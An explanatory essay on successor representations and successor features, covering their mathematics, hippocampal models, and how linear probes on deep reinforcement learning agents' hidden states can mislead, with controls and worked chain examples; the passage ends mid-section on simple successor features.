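# Decoding successor representations and successor features from the hidden states of deep reinforcement learning agents

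## Successor representations, successor features and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network that chooses actions through the activity of many units whose meaning nobody assigned beforehand. The successor representation (SR), which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is one precisely defined candidate for what this activity might encode. For each situation the agent can be in, the SR gives the time the agent can expect to spend in every other situation, with the near future counting more than the distant future. Neuroscientists have used the SR as a model of the hippocampus, and engineers have built it into artificial agents. There is less research on whether it also appears in agents that nobody designed to have it.

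### States, reward and value

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (positions in a maze, for instance), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions in each state. For a fixed policy, averaging the transition probabilities over the actions gives a table P with one row per state. Each row lists the probabilities of moving from that state to each state in one step.

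A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The value function V gives the expected sum of these discounted rewards from each state if the agent follows its policy.

For example, suppose states A, B and C lie in a line, and the policy takes the agent from A to B and from B to C. C is absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters it stays there. Let γ be 0.5, and suppose C gives a reward of 1 at every step while A and B give none. The value of C is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The same rewards start one step later from B and two steps later from A, so B has a value of 1 and A has a value of 0.5.

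*Predictive representations*, a review by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), divides the classical methods for estimating these values into two classes. A model-free algorithm learns its predictions directly from interaction with the environment. The standard technique is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate for a state a little way towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. On the chain, a model-free algorithm learns the values 0.5, 1 and 2 but keeps no record of which state follows which. A model-based algorithm estimates the transitions and rewards themselves and computes values from them, for example by simulating many trajectories and averaging the returns. This is far more flexible but requires far more computation, since the number of simulated trajectories needed grows exponentially with their length.

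The two learners adapt to change differently. If C stops giving a reward and B starts, the model-based learner corrects two entries in its list of rewards and recomputes its values, whereas the model-free learner has to unlearn its old values through new experience.

### The successor matrix

The SR stores more than the value function and computes less than a model. Formally, it is a table M whose entry for a pair of states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its policy:

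M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the chain, this successor matrix is:

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent starting in A is in A now (1), in B one step later (0.5), and in C from then on (0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.5). Every row adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at each step. The zeros are there because the agent never goes back.

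One can get M without adding up infinite series. Split the visits into the present one and all the later ones. The present visit contributes 1 to the entry for the starting state and 0 to the others; over all starting states, that is the identity matrix I. One step on, the agent stands in some next state with the probabilities in P, and its visits from there onwards are that state's own row of M, discounted once. So

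M = I + γPM.

Taking the second term to the left-hand side gives (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Row A of the table satisfies the recursion, since (1, 0, 0) plus half of row B, (0, 1, 1), is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The successor representation matrix is older than reinforcement learning. Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that it is essentially the fundamental matrix of Markov chain theory.

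Value obeys the same kind of recursion. If r is the list of rewards, one per state, then V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, which is to say

V = Mr.

The value of a state is the sum of the rewards in all states, each weighted by the discounted time the agent will spend there after starting from the first state. With r = (0, 0, 1), the product of M and r is (0.5, 1, 2), as before. If the reward moves from C to B, the same M gives (0.5, 1, 0) with no new experience and no simulation at decision time. An agent that stored M and r separately would therefore have some of the flexibility of a model-based learner while using roughly as little computation as a model-free one. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) builds a family of proposals about the brain on this property. The flexibility is more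 limited when the transitions change. If a wall blocks the way from B to C, one row of P changes, but two rows of M go out of date.

An agent can also use TD learning to learn M without knowing P. After each step from s to s′, it moves the whole row for s towards a target, which is a 1 in the position of s plus γ times the current row for s′. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) initialise M to the identity matrix, so that each state at first predicts only itself, and use a learning rate of 0.1 unless they specify otherwise. On the chain, the first step from A to B raises A's entry for B from 0 to 0.05 and leaves its entry for C at 0. The step from B to C then raises B's entry for C to 0.05. A's entry for C rises only on the second walk, to 0.0025, because it is updated from B's entry for C. With repeated walks, the rows settle at the values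 in the table. This is the same procedure that learns V, except that the error is now a list with one number per state.

Two details of the definition matter when comparing M with a network's hidden states. The first is whether M counts the present state. The M above does, but Carvalho and colleagues subtract the identity matrix to exclude it. Under their convention, B and C have identical rows, (0, 0, 1), because an agent in either state will spend all its later time in C. Studies that decode different versions of M are therefore testing for slightly different things.

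The SR also depends on the policy, so an environment has no single SR. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, 2025) describes the SR as reward-agnostic, which is true for a fixed policy because r does not appear in the formula for M. Reward still affects the SR indirectly, because an agent that learns from reward changes its policy, and P changes with it. If the agent on the chain stays put half the time in A and B, row A becomes roughly (1.33, 0.44, 0.22). Carvalho and colleagues give a maze example in which the entry for one pair of states is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one, because the second state lies on the shortest path to the goal.

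### Successor features

A table with one row and one column per state is out of the question for an agent that sees video frames. Successor features (SF) replace the states by features, that is, by numbers that describe a state. Put the features into a table Φ with one row per state. The successor features are then the expected discounted sums of future feature values,

Ψ = MΦ.

Suppose the chain has two features, "corridor", which is on in A and B, and "end", which is on in C. The successor features of A are (1.5, 0.5), those of B are (1, 1) and those of C are (0, 2). If reward is a weighted sum of features, r = Φw, then V = Ψw, and the weights w = (0, 1) recover the values 0.5, 1 and 2. When each state has its own feature, Φ is the identity matrix and Ψ is simply M. Coarser features cannot express every reward function. For example, no weights on "corridor" and "end" can produce a reward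 in B but not in A.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and general form of successor features. It attaches features to transitions instead of states and conditions the sum on the first action, so that ψ(s, a) multiplied by w gives the value of taking action a in state s. The aim was to let an agent transfer what it had learned between tasks that share an environment and differ only in w. Because ψ obeys the same recursion as a value function, with features in place of rewards, any method for learning values can in principle learn it. The features can also be learned from data. Engineers have since built deep networks around successor features.

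Barreto and colleagues also note that any reward function can be written in the linear form, since one of the features may be the reward itself. If reward is the only feature, the successor feature is the value function, and every agent that predicts value has it. A claim to have found successor features in a trained network therefore means little unless we know which features were used.

### From a grid with a barrier to the hippocampus

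Dayan came to the idea through a navigation problem in an earlier conference paper, *Navigating through Temporal Difference*. An agent learned to reach a goal on a small grid with a barrier in it. Each input unit stood for one location, and Dayan added units to predict the discounted future firing of these input units. Adjacent squares on opposite sides of the barrier could be far apart for the agent, and the predictions reflected this. The extra units sped up learning, especially when the agent could first explore without reward. But once the agent had learned to reach the goal almost optimally, the predictions shrank to the squares on its usual path and lost nearly everything they had encoded about the layout of the grid, which Dayan called "a severe limitation".

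Dayan (1993) named the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* and argued that states with similar successors should have similar representations, because how far a learner should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Stachenfeld and colleagues argue that these cells encode predictions about future locations, an idea they had first put forward in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. On their account, each cell stands for one state, the activity of the whole population in one location is a row of M, and the firing of one cell across all locations is a column. In the chain, the cell for C fires at 0.5 in A, at 1 in B and at 2 in C, so it starts firing before the animal arrives. Place cells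 do behave this way in rats that run repeatedly in one direction along a track, where their firing fields stretch backwards, against the direction of travel. Place fields also tend to stop at walls, and a map of pure distance would produce neither effect. However, the theory implies that fields should grow near a reward, and in one experiment that Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss, they stayed about the same size.

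Researchers still use the hypothesis. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) computed successor features from the paths of real rodents and compared them with recordings from the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. They classified 41.1% of the recorded cells and 35.6% of the model's units as boundary cells, and concluded that the subiculum predicts over longer horizons than the hippocampal area that sends it input. If they are right, the predictive map may be partly in the subiculum, downstream of where Stachenfeld and colleagues first looked for it.

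Stachenfeld and colleagues wrote in an October 2017 article for DeepMind's website that they wanted to try the strategy in artificial neural networks. They meant networks built for the purpose, but an ordinary agent might also learn the strategy without being designed to. Such an agent is much easier to study than a rat because the experimenter can record every unit, knows the environment completely, and can compute M for the agent's own policy instead of guessing at it.

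### Hidden states and probes

A deep agent turns an observation into an action through layers of units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. The network's hidden state is the set of these numbers at a given moment. In recurrent agents, part of this activity carries over from one time step to the next, so the hidden state also includes this memory.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from an agent's hidden state. They freeze the agent's weights, run the agent through its environment, and store the hidden state h(s) at each state together with the quantity. For the SR, that quantity is the row M(s, ·). To train a linear probe, they find weights W and a constant b that bring h(s)W + b as close as possible to that row. They keep the probe small, usually linear, because a powerful one might compute the quantity from other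 information in the hidden state.

Neuroscientists use a similar method on brains. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* trained a classifier on hippocampal activity to identify which of eight positions a dot occupied, then applied it while people saw only part of a familiar sequence, to see which positions were reactivated. In an artificial network, researchers can also change the hidden state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) altered an agent's activity using what its probes had learned, and so steered the agent's behaviour.

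### What an agent needs and what it may hold

An agent that learns from reward alone often has to predict value, which equals Mr, but it doesn't need to represent M to do so. In the chain, the agent needs only three values, while M has nine entries. When the reward is in C, any table with the same third column as M gives the same values, whatever its first two columns contain. An agent could also learn the values 0.5, 1 and 2 directly, without any table.

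Those three values are also exactly the third column of M, so a probe that recovers this column from the agent's hidden state may have found only the value function. Testing whether a probe can recover the columns for A and B would help distinguish a successor representation from the value function alone, because those columns contain the discounted visits to places where the agent has never received any reward.

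## The regression test and how it can mislead

The most direct way to look for a successor representation in an agent is to compute M for the agent's own policy and train a linear probe to predict it from the agent's activations. This takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the probe's score is harder because activations unrelated to prediction can also produce a high score.

### The procedure

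The experimenter starts with P, the table of one-step transition probabilities. In a simulator they can get it exactly. They place the agent in each state s, read off the probability π(a|s) that its policy gives to each action a, and combine these with the environment's own transition probabilities T:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s, a).

The policy used to compute P has to be the one the agent follows while the experimenter records its activations. An agent that samples its actions has a different P from one that always takes its most probable action, even if they have the same weights.

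An experimenter who can't place the agent in chosen states has to let it run and count transitions. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) points out that the samples need only be sequences of states, without rewards. Counts are unreliable for states that the agent rarely enters, and an error in one state's row of P affects the rows of M for every state that leads to it. The experimenter also has to decide what follows the end of an episode. Discounted visits accumulate at the goal if it is treated as absorbing, whereas M links the goal to the next episode's starting state if that state is counted as the goal's successor.

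M then comes from solving (I − γP)M = I. The activations go into a table H with one row per state and one column per unit. Subtracting each column's average from both H and M removes the need for a constant in the probe. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖M − HW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ is a small positive number that penalises large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)W = HᵀM, so

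W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀM.

Without the penalty, HᵀH has no inverse when there are more units than states. The experimenter chooses λ using the training data only and then scores the probe on data that it has not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the column averages).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the averages scores about 0. On new data, the score can be negative.

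The denominator subtracts the column averages so that a probe cannot score well while ignoring the hidden state. In the three-state chain from A to B to C with γ = 0.5, the squared entries of M add up to 7.5. Predicting the column averages (0.33, 0.5, 1.17) in every state accounts for 5.17 of this, so a probe that did only that would score 0.69 if deviations were measured from zero.

Scoring each column separately also helps. Half of the variance in the chain's M is in the column for C, which is the value function when the reward is in C. A pooled score gives this column as much weight as the other two together.

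### How the target changes

The discount factor used in training is a natural choice for γ, but a network may make predictions over a different horizon. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026), which computes M for states in narratives rather than for an agent, uses γ = 0.90 in its main analysis and repeats the comparison at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95.

When γ is 0, M is the identity matrix, and the regression tests only whether the probe can tell the states apart. The present state still contributes to the target at higher values of γ. If an agent walks down a long corridor without turning back, a row of M contains the entries 1, γ, γ² and so on, and their squares add up to 1/(1 − γ²). The present state's share of that sum is 1 − γ², which is 75% at γ = 0.5 and 19% at γ = 0.9. A good score at a low γ may therefore mean little more than that the network encodes where the agent is now. For this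 reason, *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* includes a comparison with the identity term removed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves the term out by counting visits from the next step onwards, with a weight of 1 for the next state, which makes the target (M − I)/γ.

Partial observability limits the score. Suppose that A and B look the same to an agent without memory. Its best prediction in either state is the average of their rows, (0.5, 0.75, 0.75). If it also predicts C's row exactly, its R² is 0.68, the highest it can reach.

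An agent with memory causes a different problem because its next move may depend on something that happened earlier, not just on its present location. The formula (I − γP)⁻¹ then describes an averaged policy that the agent does not follow. The experimenter can add the missing variable to the state, or skip P and average the discounted visits over many runs. They also have to choose between one row of H per location, which averages away whatever the memory adds, and one row per time step, which keeps it.

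### Random activations can fit M exactly

Suppose three units have activations that someone fixed by tossing coins: (1, 1, 0) in state A, (0, 1, 1) in B and (1, 1, 1) in C. These numbers contain no information about where the agent will go. Yet a probe with the following weights recovers M from them without error:

| | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
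| Unit 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In A, units 1 and 2 are on, and their weights add up to (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is row A of M. In B, the weights of units 2 and 3 add up to (0, 1, 1), and in C, the weights of all three add up to (0, 0, 2).

This works because the three activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. H therefore has an inverse, and W = H⁻¹M fits M perfectly. W = H⁻¹X would fit any other table X just as well, even one filled with random numbers. All the information about the future is in W, and it is there because the experimenter computed M and fitted W to it.

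The general condition is that the activation vectors of all the states are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are at least as many units as states. An 8×8 grid has 64 cells, so if the hidden state has 512 units, 64 random vectors will almost certainly be linearly independent. The ridge penalty does little to prevent a close fit. With one unit per state and no centring, for example, W is M/(1 + λ), so a λ of 0.01 shrinks every prediction by only about 1%.

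*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the successor matrix M is invertible and corresponds one-to-one with the transition matrix. A linear probe can therefore turn a code for the current state into M, and another can turn M back into that code. As long as the environment and the policy stay fixed, a perfect fit on the training states does not show which of the two the hidden states encode.

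An exact fit is impossible in larger environments. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with 512 recurrent units in an arena of 96×96 cells. M would have 9,216 linearly independent rows there, so the units could reproduce it only approximately. An approximate fit can also be misleading, but for a different reason.

### Position and value as substitutes for M

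Neighbouring cells in a maze usually lead to similar future states, so M changes gradually from one cell to the next. A probe can therefore predict much of M from the hidden states of a network that encodes only the agent's position, including the rows for cells left out of the probe's training.

The chain shows how well a linear probe can predict M from a single number. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that is 0 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, and another has a single unit that holds the value of each state (0.5, 1 and 2). The table gives the R² of a linear probe on the same three states it was fitted to. The last column uses the M of a slower policy, which stays put half the time in A and B.

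| Hidden state | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Slower policy, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units, coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit, position | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| One unit, value | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

With only three states, a single random unit would score 0.5 on average, so the example overstates the problem. But the network is the same throughout, so the increase from 0.50 to 0.88 as γ rises occurs only because M becomes easier to predict from position.

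Trained agents encode position. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maps the activity of individual units in navigation agents and finds units that respond to particular locations, as place cells do. It also finds units that respond to a coloured wall that serves as a landmark.

A probe meant to find value has already picked up position instead. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in agents that play Pong, using a method that needs no labels. They trained a probe to give opposite outputs for the same moment seen from the two players' sides, since one player's gain is the other's loss. In some layers, the probe tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both reverse when the players swap places, so they meet the condition without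 being value. A probe trained on the value network's outputs could identify value in the policy network, though Dumas and colleagues did not check it against the rewards that the agents went on to receive. A regression on M has labels, so it is less likely to pick up an arbitrary feature of the game, but it can still pick up position, because position does predict M.

Walls are the most useful places to test whether a probe is reading the successor representation or just position. Adjacent cells on opposite sides of a wall can have very different rows of M, as in Dayan's grid, and *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) notes that the cells' values can be very different too. If a probe gives similar rows for both cells, it is probably reading position.

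### Controls

The experimenter has to test the probe on whole states held out from its training data. New time steps are not enough, because the agent will have visited most of the same states during training, and the probe can identify the state and reproduce its row of M. With whole states held out, a random code fails because the vector for a new state is unrelated to the vectors the probe was trained on. It is better to hold out an entire room than scattered cells, which make the test too easy for a position code because the probe can interpolate between their neighbours.

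Even a true successor representation will not score 1 on held-out states. Suppose the agent's hidden state at each state of the chain is exactly that state's row of M, and the probe learns from A and B only. The entries for B and C are equal in both rows, so the probe cannot learn that they can differ. For C it predicts (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 0, 2). Running the same split with M in place of H gives the highest score to expect.

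Baselines show how much of the score comes from the input. In an image of a grid where one bright pixel marks the agent, the pixels identify the state, so a probe on the raw image fits M perfectly on the training states. An untrained network preserves much of this information. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compares its networks with the exact SR before and after training. In one grid, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.34 when the agent had a restricted view, and from 0.11 to 0.33 when it could see the whole grid. Without the correlations from before training, the two results would look equally strong.

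Coordinates are also a necessary baseline, but x and y alone are a weak one because networks can encode position more flexibly, with units that respond to small areas. A fairer baseline uses a similar number of artificial place cells. The hidden state should predict something about M that these cells cannot, particularly around walls.

Shuffling the rows of M among the states breaks the link between each state and its future. If the probe fits the shuffled table as well as the real one, it has enough weights to fit anything. A better fit to the real table does not rule out a position code, because shuffling also destroys the gradual change from cell to cell, which makes the table harder to fit from position. The M of a mirror-image maze is a stricter control because it is just as smooth as the original.

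Another way to keep the smoothness is to replace M with the successor matrix of a random walk or of another agent in the same maze. If the hidden state reflects the agent's own policy, the probe should predict the agent's own M better. The difference is evidence of this only if it is larger than position alone would produce, because the two matrices may not be equally easy to predict. For example, the unit that encodes position on the chain scores 0.75 on the agent's own M and 0.67 on the slower policy's.

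A sweep over γ needs the same correction. The score of a position code can rise steadily with γ, as it does on the chain, because a few smooth patterns (the leading eigenvectors of M) account for more of the table as γ increases. A peak at one value of γ that is absent from the scores for the coordinates would be more informative than a high score at any single value.

The strongest test of the position explanation is to change M while keeping the positions the same. Moving the goal or adding a wall changes the agent's routes, so the same cell has a different future. The experimenter trains one agent on many goals or layouts, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the others. If the hidden state encodes only position, the probe makes the same prediction for a cell under every goal or layout. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that a single decoder could predict position in many different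 arenas, as one would expect of a position code, whereas M would have to differ between arenas.

This test can still mislead, because the position, the goal and the walls together determine M. If the network gives every combination its own activation vector, the probe can again learn the right row of M for each. The test therefore needs new combinations, and too many of them for the probe to memorise.

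None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information. To test that, the experimenter has to edit the activations. Adding Δm W⁺ to the hidden state, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, is the smallest edit that changes the decoded row by Δm, provided the probe can produce that change. The experimenter then compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour after a random edit of the same size. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used edits of this general kind on a recurrent agent. Zhang, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shifted the hidden states of two networks that simulate Atari games along directions found by probes, and the networks' predictions changed accordingly.

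For the SR, the formula V = Mr predicts more specifically that an edit that raises the expected visits to a rewarded state should raise the agent's value estimate by the reward times the change in visits. If the state has no reward, the same edit should not change the estimate. An edit along a direction that only encodes position need not follow this pattern.

### A worked model: hidden automata

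*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, July 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, applies many of these controls to the simpler question of whether agents trained on reward learn the current state of their task at all. Its tasks use finite automata, machines with a handful of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, which in the parity task is "even".

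Because the automaton is known, Allchin could compute the best possible success rate exactly. Let V(q, n) be the chance of success from state q with n steps left, and let p be the probability that the agent controls a step. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. With steps remaining, V(q, n) is p times the value after the best symbol plus (1 − p) times the average value over all symbols. In the parity task, this gives 0.75, because the agent always succeeds if it controls the last step and succeeds half the time if it does not. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum.

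Allchin trained recurrent networks with 128 units on such tasks and fitted a linear probe to predict the state. The score was the probe's accuracy on new episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. As a control, Allchin trained the same probe to predict arbitrary labels. If a probe learns these just as well as the state, its accuracy is little evidence about what the network represents. Allchin also trained the same architecture directly on the correct states. This network reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so a failure of the reward-trained agent could not be due to the size of the network.

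On the parity task, agents trained with A2C, a simple policy-learning method, earned 0.66 of the optimum, about the same as random play. The probe beat always guessing the most common answer by only 0.01. With PPO, a stronger training method, the agents earned 0.79 and the probe's advantage rose to 0.13, still far below the roughly 0.46 achieved with the supervised network. In tasks where the state is the remainder of a binary number after division by k, Allchin compared PPO agents trained only on reward with agents also trained to predict the true state. The probe's advantage on the reward-only agents was 99% of its advantage on the others when k was 3, but only 31% when k was 11.

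The largest experiment used 153 new random automata. In 103 of them, every symbol permutes the states, so no symbol takes two different states to the same one, and the agent cannot rely on recent symbols alone. Allchin counted the state as not recovered if the probe closed less than half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state and perfect accuracy. The probe failed this test for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50. With a small non-linear probe, 103 of these 106 failures remained.

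Probing the agents on random play instead of their own behaviour confirmed 102 of the failures and found 10 more. In those 10 cases, the agent's own behaviour had concentrated on some of the states, which made the probe look better than it was. Regressions on M can mislead in the same way, because an agent that has learned a route spends most of its time in a few cells.

Most of the failures are weak evidence about competent agents, because 104 of the 106 involved agents that had not mastered their tasks, earning less than 0.85 of the optimum. There is clearer evidence that the probe can succeed on agents that perform poorly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe beat the most frequent guess by 0.62, but the agents earned only 0.41 of the optimum.

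Editing the activations showed that an agent does not always use a state that the probe can read. Allchin changed the hidden state along the direction for another state and checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to that state. In a task where the sequence had to end in 101, the agent switched in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, the edits did no better than random ones. In seven agents trained with a loss for the state, the edits produced the switch in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

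In a smaller test with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the state with 0.87 accuracy (chance was about 0.14) before the model had any training on the task. Comparing the trained model only with chance would have wrongly attributed that accuracy to the reward.

Allchin did not test for successor representations, but the negative results are still relevant to them. Each state has its own row of M, so a network that does not encode the current state cannot encode the full row either. The positive results do not show that an agent has learned successor representations, because in an automaton with five states, a probe that can identify the state can also produce that state's row of M, whether or not the agent predicts anything.

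### How much direct evidence there is

No published study appears to have run the full regression, predicting the exact M from activations with these controls, on a deep agent trained only on reward, though several have done parts of it.

*Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) trains a DQN, a network that learns the values of actions, in a simulated maze. It then assembles the trained network's outputs for all states into a transition table and calculates the successor matrix from that table. This calculation is the first half of the regression test. It does not involve the hidden state, and it would work equally well for an agent that picks its actions from a list, because every policy has a successor matrix.

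Chua and colleagues come closer, with a non-linear decoder that predicts the exact SR from a network's activity. However, the decoder's input is the output of networks built to compute successor features, so the experiment is a useful positive control but doesn't show what networks learn from reward alone.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression on the hidden states of recurrent agents trained with PPO to predict each agent's position at various times before and after the present. The agents had to find food and water and avoid predators while seeing only a small part of the arena. The researchers fitted the regression on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. It predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement.

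The regression predicted position at one future moment, which is related to a discounted count of visits but is not the same thing. The agents were trained on reward and on an additional loss for reporting their current position. When the researchers removed that loss, the regression no longer did better than chance, so the result does not show that agents learn something like an SR from reward alone. The dependence on this loss also weakens the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics", at least as far as the decoding is concerned.

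It also suggests that a linear probe could not have recovered the full M from the reward-only agents. Because M is invertible, an agent's coordinates are a linear function of its row of M, so if one linear probe could recover M, another could recover position. The agents may still have encoded position non-linearly, or made predictions about other things, such as when they would next find food.

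## Networks built to compute successor features

If the regression on M fails for an ordinary agent, either the agent does not encode M or the method cannot detect it. To tell which, an experimenter can run the same regression on a network built to compute successor features. Researchers have built such networks since 2016, but some are less reliable as positive controls than a reader would expect from their names.

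### Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning

*Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) describes a network, DSR, that learns from images and has four parts. The encoder turns the image of state s into a list of features, φ(s), which the other three parts take as input.

| Part | Input | Output | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | image of s | features φ(s) | the errors of the reward regressor and the decoder |
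| Reward regressor | φ(s) | φ(s)·w | squared error in the immediate reward |
| Decoder | φ(s) | reconstructed image | squared error in the pixels |
| Successor branch | φ(s) and an action a | ψ(s, a) | TD loss on the features |

The reward regressor is just a list of weights w, one per feature. The successor branch is a deep network of its own, and its TD loss is

‖φ(s) + γψ⁻(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖².

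Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, and ψ⁻ is an older copy of the branch, used to keep the target steady. This is the TD update for M with the features of the current state in place of the 1. The agent takes the action with the highest value ψ(s, a)·w, except when it explores at random.

Training alternates between updating the encoder, the decoder and w together and updating the successor branch with those three held fixed, so the TD loss never changes the features. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2017) blocks the same gradient in a network for Atari games. This separation is convenient for testing probes because only the branch learns about the future, after the encoder has reduced its input to features of the present image and reward.

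In a grid maze and a four-room map in the game *Doom*, DSR earned about as much reward as DQN, which learns action values directly. When Kulkarni and colleagues raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3, updating w alone was enough to adapt the value estimate for the starting state. This is an easy test because the best route to the goal stays the same, so the old successor features remain correct. The successor features of an agent that moved at random give more direct evidence about the branch. When Kulkarni and colleagues grouped states by the similarity of these features, the boundaries between groups in *Doom* fell mostly at the entrances to rooms, although the results were noisy.

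### Combining the successor features of several policies

DSR has one successor branch. Barreto and colleagues store the successor features of several policies, one for each task the agent has learned, and reuse them when the rewards change. In a new task, the agent estimates the new w by regression on the rewards it receives. It then evaluates every stored policy ψᵢ under these weights and picks the action with the highest value among all of them:

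π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

This procedure is called generalised policy improvement. Suppose the features are food and water, and an agent at a fork has one policy for finding each. Under the food policy, going left gives successor features of (0.8, 0) and going right gives (0.4, 0). Under the water policy, left gives (0, 0.4) and right gives (0, 0.8). If the new task rewards water and penalises food equally, w is (−1, 1) and the four values are −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The agent goes right because that action has the highest value.

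Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If the values are off by up to ε, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9. They also bound the loss relative to the best policy for the new task, and this bound shrinks as the new w gets closer to that of a task the agent has already solved.

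An agent that used successor features to reuse old policies was tested on 250 navigation tasks in a continuous space with four rooms, where the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of an agent that reused old policies without successor features. Agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance faster than an agent whose features predicted the rewards perfectly, so good performance does not show that a network has learned features that predict the rewards perfectly.

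In another experiment, an agent controlling a simulated robotic arm learned to reach 4 of 12 targets and also improved on the other 8, although it had no successor features specific to those 8 tasks. A policy that combines stored policies can differ from all of them, in which case no branch contains its M. An experimenter who uses such an agent as a control should therefore compare each branch with the M of the policy that branch was trained on.

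### How features collapse

The TD loss alone cannot produce useful features, because it has a trivial solution, called representation collapse, in which φ and ψ are the same in every state. Suppose the loss also trained the encoder, and the network made φ equal to 1 and ψ equal to 2 in every state. With γ = 0.5, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is what the branch predicts, so the loss is zero. In general, any constant ψ gives zero loss if φ = (1 − γ)ψ.

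The successor features of a collapsed network are correct, because every row of the chain's M adds up to 2, so a feature that is always 1 has a discounted sum of 2. But they contain no information about which state the agent is in. Chua and colleagues observed the collapse in a grid with two rooms, where the successor features of different states came to point in nearly the same direction and the agent performed poorly.

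DSR's decoder prevents collapse because it cannot reconstruct different images from identical features. But when the image shows the whole grid, the agent's move changes only a few pixels, so the decoder can reach a low reconstruction error while barely capturing the agent's position. Chua and colleagues tested successor features with a reconstruction loss in this setting, and the features' correlation with the exact SR was 0.11 before training and 0.10 after. This type of network may therefore be a poor positive control in a maze seen from above.

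### Simple successor features

Chua and colleagues drop both the decoder and the TD loss on features. One of their two losses is the squared error in the predicted reward, and it changes only w. Letting it change the features too can push them all towards zero when rewards are rare. The other is an ordinary Q-learning loss on the value ψ(s, a, w)·w:

½ (R + γ maxₐ′ ψ(s′, a′, w)·w − ψ(s, a, w)·w)².

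This loss trains the branch and the encoder. Constant features no longer minimise the losses, because rewards differ between states.

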